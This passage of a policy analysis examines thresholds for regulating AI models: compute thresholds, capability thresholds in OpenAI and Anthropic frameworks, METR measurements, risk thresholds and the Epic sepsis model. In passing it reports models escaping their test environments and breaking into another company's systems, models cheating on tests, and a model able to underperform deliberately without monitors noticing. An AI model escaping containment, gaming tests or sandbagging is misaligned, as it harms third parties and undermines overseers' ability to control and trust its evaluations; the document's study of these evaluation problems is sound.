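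Heim and Koessler accept that risk estimates and capability tests track danger more closely than training compute does. "Effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods, also tracks it more closely. But all three are harder to measure, and capability tests can't be run until the model exists. The number of users isn't known until after release.

Heim and Koessler support using compute only to flag models for scrutiny. They call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer study, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. If a regulator imposes precautions on the basis of compute alone, it should be able to lift them later. They also think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all.

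In a 2024 paper, Sara Hooker doubts that compute tracks risk and expects fixed thresholds to become obsolete quickly. One reply is that she overlooks the thresholds' modest role as a first filter. This reply works for large models that turn out to be harmless, since a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary testing and paperwork. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because if the first filter misses a model, nobody may examine it at all.

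### Too many models above the line

A compute threshold is useful only if the regulator can examine the models it selects. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that around 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and two with more than 10^26 (cited in Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Kumar and Manning's middle estimate is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% chance that the number falls between 103 and 306.

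Kumar and Manning start with the total compute available for AI and assume that it grows about fourfold a year. This growth rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They also assume that developers use 40% of this compute to train the models they release, and 30% from 2027. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.

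Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it, or 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP, went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If these models had averaged 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, there would have been about eight of them. Kumar and Manning assume that the pattern from 2017 to 2023 continues, and they repeat the calculation many times with different values for the growth rate and the size of the largest model.

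The number of new models above a fixed threshold rises each year because training compute is increasing across the whole distribution of models. The higher American threshold only delays this. Kumar and Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a middle estimate of 81.

The number of models the EU regulates may differ from these estimates. Some models will never be available in Europe, and video and image generators may not count as general-purpose, but companies that modify someone else's model could take on duties of their own. Kumar and Manning rely on a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so their middle estimates are probably too low. The range is wide, but even its lower end is more than three times the number of models in April 2025.

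If many models exceed the threshold by 2028, the regulator will have to examine each one less thoroughly, hire many more people or raise the threshold. A large number wouldn't prove that the threshold is too low, because more models may really pose serious risks by then. However, Erben and colleagues think that 10^25 FLOP already captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

### A biology model below the line

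Compute thresholds can miss models such as ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. The company trained it on the sequences, structures and functions of proteins, and used it to design a fluorescent protein very different from any known in nature. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one.

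No public evidence shows that ESM3 is dangerous. The worry is that a model of this kind could help someone design a harmful protein, and that this ability depends on specialised data as much as on compute. Under the formula for many sources and many places, a unit of compute may do far more harm in biology than in a general chatbot, but a single compute threshold for all models treats the two as equal.

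Lowering the European threshold to 10^24 wouldn't solve this, because it would cover many ordinary language models and probably still exclude ESM3. The Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model requires it to generate language, and ESM3 generates proteins. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which can help the Commission designate a general-purpose model that also handles biology, but the Commission can't designate a model that isn't general-purpose.

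A separate threshold for biology would work better. Biden's executive order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and ESM3 used about ten times that amount. A regulator could set such thresholds for a few dangerous fields, as the nitrogen researchers did for different types of vegetation. But it would need to know in advance which fields to worry about, and a developer could avoid the biology threshold by mixing in other data.

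Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute may pose significant risks, and they expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. Relying on other laws is reasonable where they exist, but it gives no protection where only the compute rule requires developers to look for dangerous abilities before release.

### Distillation and computing at the time of use

ESM3 is an unusual case, but two common techniques also make compute a weaker proxy for ordinary language models. One is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. The small model learns from worked answers and can acquire many of the large model's abilities with much less compute.

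Suppose a model with 300 billion parameters, whose training compute was well above the European threshold, generates 1 trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this requires 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Another company then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on the text, which takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if the regulator counts both steps, the smaller model's total is 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. It would cross the threshold only if the regulator also counted the compute used to train the larger model.

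If a large model's training compute also counted toward the small models distilled from it, thousands of harmless models would be assigned a large compute figure that their developers might not even know. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 instead included models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. This covers small models based on their relationship to the large one, without adding its operations to their totals.

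The other technique is to let a model compute for longer when answering a question. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these models often do better with more time. The European count stops at release, so it omits this computation. Two customers could get very different abilities from the same model by running it with very different amounts of computing power.

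Heim and Koessler cite estimates that other improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^25. Training methods also improve, so each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability.

Training compute remains useful because companies have tended to use efficiency gains from better methods to train even larger models, so the most advanced models are still likely to be among those trained with the most compute. A threshold is now less reliable for ruling out danger in models below it than for identifying potentially dangerous models above it. Erben and colleagues warn that detailed rules for counting the compute used by each new technique would encourage developers to design around the rules.

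### Which way the line should move

If developers need less compute each year for the same abilities, a compute threshold intended to catch a certain level of ability should fall. Erben and colleagues give two reasons why it might rise instead. Society may adapt to abilities that were once dangerous, for example by using AI to defend computer networks, and regulators can examine only a limited number of models.

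The JRC study recommends raising the European threshold to 10^26 for now and reviewing it twice a year, with the aim of concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Each review would consider how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training methods have become. Lennart Heim worked on both this study and the 2024 defence of compute thresholds, so their agreement about the value of compute is not independent confirmation. The JRC says the study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

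Erben and colleagues also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning expect such a threshold to capture about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, which fits the target of 10 to 20 much better than a fixed threshold of 10^26 would.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run can exempt a model that hasn't become any safer. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and that run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and a model trained with 10^26 is covered. If the largest run then grows fourfold, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the same model is no longer covered. Marginal risk has a similar problem, because a rising baseline makes each new model look acceptable. A moving threshold suits a regulator that wants early warning of new abilities, but keeping every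 sufficiently dangerous model under control requires a threshold based on ability, and training compute doesn't remain a reliable proxy for ability for long.

The timing of notification matters as much as the level of the threshold. Companies commit large sums to a training run, so they know roughly how big it will be before it starts. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notification when the company has allocated the computing power, typically three to four weeks before training, followed by more detailed reports after training and once the model is final. The first notice would help the regulator prepare, but it would contain little about risk because the model can't be tested before it is trained.

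### What the Commission has done so far

France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus, that left the threshold unchanged. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025).

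In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note in which the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission follows this plan, it will update the threshold before it clarifies the harder question of which models below it pose systemic risk.

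Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. On its website, the Commission gives the threshold as 10^25 and describes it as under review.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It asked developers about the safety and security of their models, and sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from late November, describes further requests to OpenAI and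 Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment. It does not mention a new threshold or the designation of any model.

Reports that the European Commission designated several models as posing systemic risk in May 2026 lack official confirmation. A model above the compute threshold is already presumed to pose systemic risk, so it doesn't need a designation. A confirmed designation of a model below the threshold would be more significant, because it would show how the Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII. The law requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should eventually show whether the reports are correct.

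### A trigger based on the number of users

Some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how advanced it is. A mediocre model with a bias against certain job applicants can do a lot of damage if thousands of employers use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), another JRC study, therefore proposes a trigger based on reach to complement compute and capability tests.

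The proposal defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They may use the developer's own website or app, or another company's product that sends their requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). The proposal covers the level of use at which providers must begin to report, what they must report and how the trigger is calibrated. The reporting level is meant to spare providers of little-used models the paperwork.

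Users are easier to count in a developer's own app than through its API. The developer knows how many accounts are active in its app, but through the API it may see only one business customer, such as a bank with 2 million customers of its own. Adding up figures from different products can also count the same person several times. A regulator could ask the business customers for their numbers, but this would spread the burden to many more companies.

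Calibrating the trigger means choosing the number of users at which reach becomes a concern. Suppose the EU chose 45 million users, a tenth of its population and the threshold for a very large online platform under its Digital Services Act. The results for three invented models would be as follows.

| Model | Direct users | Where they are | Share of EU population | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
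| General assistant | 50 million | Spread evenly across the EU | 11% | Crossed |
| Health adviser in a minority language | 900,000 | One country of 1.4 million people | 0.2% | Not crossed |
| Assistant for benefit decisions | 3,000 officials | One ministry that serves 2 million claimants | Less than 0.001% | Not crossed |

The health adviser is a possible hot spot. If it gave harmful advice to 1% of its users, it would affect 9,000 people in the small country. The general assistant has about 156,000 users there, so the same error rate would affect about 1,600. A regulator relying on the EU-wide count would focus on the general assistant, although the health adviser would do more than five times as much damage in that country.

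Lowering the EU-wide threshold to 900,000 users would cover the health adviser, but it would also cover every other model with that many users spread across the EU. A better solution would be to add a threshold for each member state, such as use by 10% of its population. Providers would then have to count users by country, which is easy for an app but harder through an API. The existing criterion of 10,000 business users wouldn't cover the adviser if the small country had only a few hundred clinics.

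A national test would still miss the assistant for benefit decisions, because the claimants never interact with it. Peter Norwood, a researcher at the campaign group Finance Watch, criticised the Digital Omnibus and warned that a biased model could cause someone to be refused a loan without their knowledge, Euronews reported. Neither the loan applicant nor the benefit claimant would appear in a count of direct users. A regulator could ask providers to estimate how many people their customers' decisions affect, but the ministry and the bank are much better placed to know. For these cases, the EU relies on its separate duties for high-risk uses, which apply to the system in its setting, whatever the size of the underlying model.

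## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Training compute can identify models for closer study before they are trained, but their dangerous abilities only show up in tests. Leading AI developers therefore use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act, notes that the company's own safety thresholds don't depend on the compute figures in those laws.

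A capability threshold is the same wherever people use the model. This suits risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, because someone can get help from a model in one country and do harm in another. But the same model is far more dangerous with some tools, safeguards and users than with others, and a capability threshold doesn't account for those differences.

### What the companies count as dangerous

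OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, defined as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High for models that make an existing danger significantly worse and Critical for those that create a new kind of danger.

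| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training to make a known weapon | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological weapon without human help once connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
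| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and have adequate safeguards before release | Have adequate safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified them |

The Critical level applies during development because models can cause harm before they are released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for example, describes models that escaped their isolated environment during cyber tests and broke into another company's systems.

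Anthropic makes a similar distinction in biology and chemistry. Its CB-1 threshold concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new weapons that could do far more damage. In 2026 it found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model therefore needs safeguards against people seeking help with known weapons, but not the stronger measures that CB-2 would require.

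OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm, measure the ability and show that the harm wasn't already possible with the tools available in 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't meet these criteria, and said that many of persuasion's risks need society-wide solutions. A chatbot that gave millions of people slightly worse medical advice would probably fall outside the framework too, even if the total harm were large.

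### From test scores to a decision

To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after release.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for the automated tests in advance. These are scores that indicate a model may have crossed the real threshold. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an outside evaluation. It also judges whether the safeguards are adequate. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Anthropic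 also combines tests with expert judgement, so neither company bases its decision on a single score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests that the company uses to judge whether the model meets the Critical threshold for biology.

| What the model has to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a virus will assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
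| How mutations change what a human protein does | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve alongside its host's DNA | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

For three of the four thresholds, OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts and said that choosing a number was difficult. The tests measure skills that a weapon-maker might need rather than the making of weapons. People chose the thresholds, and there is no known tipping point at a score such as 0.60. Astra fell short of all four thresholds, which is better evidence than any single result, although the thresholds all depend on similar expert guesses.

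Astra did much better on a test for the High level that asks models to find mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures. It scored 48%, while the 80th-percentile score among 12 biologists with doctorates was 36%. OpenAI applies its High safeguards in biology and has begun to prepare for Critical. Astra is therefore in roughly the same position as Claude Opus 5.5, capable enough to need safeguards against known weapons but not judged capable enough to need those against new ones. The two companies use their own definitions and tests, so the models aren't necessarily equally capable.

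### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments.

| Date | OpenAI's finding | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored its use as an agent and paused work that didn't meet the new controls |
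| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Required its strictest security for all work with Astra, while many training and test runs remained paused |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release, but limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers |
| 3 September | No change | Began the release |

The weeks between the announcement and the designation were in effect a zone of uncertainty. They began when OpenAI could no longer rule out the dangerous ability and ended when it thought it had shown that the ability was there. OpenAI tightened its controls at the start of this period, much as the scientists who defined the planetary boundaries set their carbon dioxide limit at the safe end of the uncertain range. OpenAI's framework supports acting this early, because it requires extra safeguards for models that the company forecasts will become Critical,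 as well as for those that already have.

Acting early makes sense when precautions cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. If an attack would do $200 billion of damage, precautions that cost $1 billion and halve the chance of it are worth the money if that chance was above 1% to begin with. Precautions can be expensive, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The phrase "cannot rule out" could also describe a chance of 2% or 60%, and the case for an expensive precaution is much stronger at 60%.

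OpenAI didn't follow its framework exactly. In 2025 it said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still only planning the update. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead kept working on Astra wherever the new controls were in place. On 28 August, four days before the designation, it restarted a large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it had held back. This fits the rule if the new controls count as adequate safeguards, a judgment OpenAI made itself.

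### The evidence for the designation

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The score probably overstates Astra's ability, because in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

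OpenAI's experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break into the browser, without suggesting how. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system and gained full control of it within 12 hours.

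Irregular, an outside security company, was less impressed by Astra. The model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target.

OpenAI's definition requires unaided attacks on "many" well-protected critical systems, and one browser and one operating system don't meet that requirement. The browser test better fits the alternative definition, which is new strategies for attacking protected targets from a general instruction. The failures in Irregular's tests don't prove that its best-protected targets were beyond Astra, since a longer attempt might have succeeded. The designation was reasonable, but a less cautious panel could have read the same evidence and waited. So precaution influenced the final finding as well as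 the earlier steps.

### How large measurement error can be

The work of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows how imprecise a measure of general ability can be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

To find the horizon, METR has the model attempt many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, the chance of success is

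P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. With a horizon of 16 hours and b at 0.6, a model would complete about 77% of four-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks.

METR's 2026 estimate of the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide largely because few of the test tasks take people that long. If a regulator had set a threshold at 24 hours, the measurement couldn't show whether the model was over it. A cautious regulator would use the top of the interval and count the model as over, while a permissive one would use the bottom and count it as under. OpenAI and Anthropic don't define their cyber or biological thresholds by time horizon, but anyone who sets a threshold on a test score faces the same choice.

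The regulator may also be unsure at what horizon harm begins. If the range is 20 to 100 hours, a cautious regulator would set the threshold at 20 hours and compare it with the upper end of the model's interval, 55 hours. Being cautious about both the threshold and the model's horizon would catch more of the dangerous models, but also some harmless ones, including this one if its true horizon were 10 hours.

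GPT-5.6 Sol has three different time horizons, depending on how METR scores cheating. A model cheats when it passes a test by exploiting a weakness in it instead of doing the task. For example, a model might attempt ten long tasks, solve four honestly, cheat on three and fail the other three.

| How cheating counts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Left out | 4 of 7 | 57% |
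| As success | 7 of 10 | 70% |

The model's horizon is shorter than these tasks by the first method and longer by the other two. Running more tests wouldn't resolve this difference, because the methods measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how much useful work the model does, but for a cyber threshold, finding an unintended way past a control may be the ability the test is meant to detect.

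Test scores can also misrepresent a model's ability. OpenAI retired a biology test in which models had to find the one protein among five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some early versions of the model worked out that there was only one from a label in the test software that contained the words "single_true". A model could also score too low on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing. Researchers had put the model in settings designed to push it to evade detection, so the result shows that it can hide its ability but not that it does so unprompted. For models that hide their ability, OpenAI's framework calls for better testing methods or a deliberately high estimate of that ability.

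### The case for one worldwide threshold

A cyberattack or a biological attack can start wherever access to a dangerous model is least restricted and do harm somewhere else. The disasters OpenAI plans for include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of power or water systems, and a break-in at international financial institutions. An attacker could get help with any of these through a hosting service in one country and strike in another, and a new pathogen would spread across borders by itself.

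In the formula for many sources and many places, this means that the coefficients don't depend on the source. Hospitals may be easier to attack in one country than in another, but they are no safer when the attacker uses a model hosted abroad. Strict local limits on access therefore give little protection. An attacker who can choose among ten hosting services will use the one that blocks no dangerous requests, even if the other nine block 99% of them and the average across all ten is about 89%.

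This is a stronger argument for common limits than any that applied to river water or nitrogen, because a country that restricts dangerous models remains exposed to everyone else's, while most of the benefit of protecting a country's rivers stays within that country. The argument supports equal minimum safeguards at every access point rather than a cap on the number of models. OpenAI has accordingly called on governments to place security duties on developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users.

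Thresholds that each company sets for itself don't provide this protection. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could relax its safeguards, but one careless developer could still lead others to lower theirs.

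In November 2026 OpenAI proposed shared thresholds for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company argues that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before they go past each threshold. Otherwise the more cautious ones would fall behind. It wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

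perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For three words to which a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity, where lower is better, is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words.

Perplexity is a slightly closer measure of ability than training compute, because it measures how much a model has learned rather than how much computing went into it, but it has serious problems as a shared standard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the news site TechCrunch. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal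 code. A general measure of prediction doesn't distinguish a model that knows a lot about viruses from one that knows a lot about law, so a common threshold for biological or cyber risk would still need tests in those fields.

### One model with different levels of risk

Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with two levels of safeguards. A test of the underlying model's full abilities should give the same result for both, but the risk differs because it also depends on what the safeguards block and who has access.

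OpenAI did something similar with Astra. Most customers get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use more of Astra's abilities for defensive work. OpenAI planned to widen that access through its Daybreak Blue programme. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. It refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

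What a model can do also depends on its tools. In the browser test, Astra had the source code, debugging software, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants. A customer who can only exchange messages with the model can do much less with it. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this by requiring a new assessment when deployment conditions change significantly. Examples include letting customers retrain a model or publishing its parameters, which lets anyone run it without the company's filters.

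The following invented figures show how far the risk of a single model can vary. The last column multiplies the three before it.

| Deployment | Malicious attempts a year | Share that get past the safeguards | Chance that the attack then succeeds | Severe attacks expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot with strong filters and no tools | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | One in 1,000 years |
| Vetted security teams with full tools | 0.1 | 100% | 5% | One in 200 years |
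| Stolen copy without safeguards | 5 | 100% | 5% | One in 4 years |

The model exceeds the capability threshold in all three cases, yet the stolen copy is 250 times as dangerous as the public chatbot. Vetting users makes malicious attempts rare, but nothing else hinders the ones that occur.

### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A risk threshold would limit what the last column of the table shows. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe the resulting harm may be. A risk threshold might, for example, prohibit a model from adding more than a one in 1,000 chance a year of an attack that kills thousands of people. Risk is closer than capability to what people care about, and it also depends on the model's safeguards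 and users.

Risk is much harder to estimate than ability because it depends on a chain of events, most of them rare or unprecedented. Testers can check whether a model finds a security flaw, but they can't run an experiment to find out how many people will try to attack a power grid next year. Attackers also change their methods when a safeguard stops them, so past attempts are a poor guide to future ones.

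Small uncertainties about each step in a risk estimate multiply. If there are between one and ten malicious attempts a year, 1% to 10% of them get past the safeguards, and 1% to 10% of those succeed, we should expect between one severe attack in 10,000 years and one in ten years. A risk threshold of one in 1,000 years lies well inside that range, so the estimate couldn't show whether the model met it. A company that wanted to release the model would also be tempted to choose the lower figures.

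For this reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Developers would base most decisions on capabilities until they can estimate risk more reliably. This is sensible and would improve on current practice. OpenAI's framework states how severe a harm must be to count, but not what probability of that harm is acceptable. It requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the company decides how much is sufficient.

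Even with better methods, a developer couldn't estimate the risk alone. It can test how often its filters fail, but a hospital or electricity company knows far more about its own defences and how long it could keep working after an attack.

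## One AI model in different hospitals and languages

Local knowledge matters in everyday uses of AI as well as in defending against attacks. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the same software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its alerts have been far more reliable in some hospitals than in others. Similarly, some language models refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language.

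A single overall score hides both problems. Testing a model wherever people use it would help reveal them, but a small hospital sees too few sepsis patients to do this alone.

### What the sepsis model predicts

Epic Systems makes the electronic health records that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software alerts staff to check the patient, who may then get antibiotics and fluids sooner.

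Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. A false alarm occurs when the model flags a patient without sepsis. Lowering the threshold catches more cases of sepsis but also causes more false alarms.

For a sepsis model, the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC doesn't show how many false alarms staff will get at the threshold they use.

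### Version 1 in one hospital and in nine

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, based on data from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of only 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

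At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, so the alerts could have sped up treatment in at most 7% of sepsis cases.

Part of the gap between the two results comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

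In 2023, Lyons and colleagues compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues later obtained each hospital's results for their 2026 paper, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

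| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The link with the sepsis rate comes mostly from hospitals A and B, where the model was barely better than guessing. Among the other seven hospitals, the rate explains little. The model worked much better at hospital E than at hospital H, even though E had more sepsis. A hospital's result could not have been reliably predicted from its sepsis rate alone.

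### Why one alert threshold does not suit every hospital

Even if a model recognised sepsis equally well everywhere, its alerts would be more useful in some hospitals than in others. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, and the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% in both.

| | Sepsis rate of 2% | Sepsis rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 100 |
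| Correct alerts | 12 | 60 |
| Patients without sepsis | 980 | 900 |
| False alarms | 98 | 90 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 12 of 110 (11%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |

If p is the sepsis rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of alerts that are correct is

s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)).

The two hospitals get similar numbers of false alarms, but the one with more sepsis gets five times as many correct alerts.

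Now suppose staff at both hospitals can cope with up to four false alarms for every correct alert, so at least 20% of alerts must be correct. The hospitals can choose among three thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts (2% hospital) | Missed cases (2% hospital) | Correct alerts (10% hospital) | Missed cases (10% hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 75% | 6% | 4 | 26% | 20 |
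| Middle | 60% | 90% | 11% | 8 | 40% | 40 |
| High | 40% | 97% | 21% | 12 | 60% | 60 |

The hospital with little sepsis has to use the high threshold. The hospital with more sepsis can use the low one and catch 80 of its 100 cases. If a regulator required the high threshold everywhere, the hospital with more sepsis would miss 40 more cases. If it required the low one, staff at the hospital with little sepsis would get 245 false alarms along with 16 correct alerts, and might start to ignore them all.

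In practice, sensitivity and specificity also change from place to place. Patel and colleagues cite another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient will die within a year. At a threshold of 45, its sensitivity was 63% in a study of patients with advanced cancer but only 23% in a study of older adults in general.

### What changed in version 2

Version 1 gave each piece of information the same weight in every hospital. It also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Epic released version 2 in 2022 to address criticisms of version 1, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

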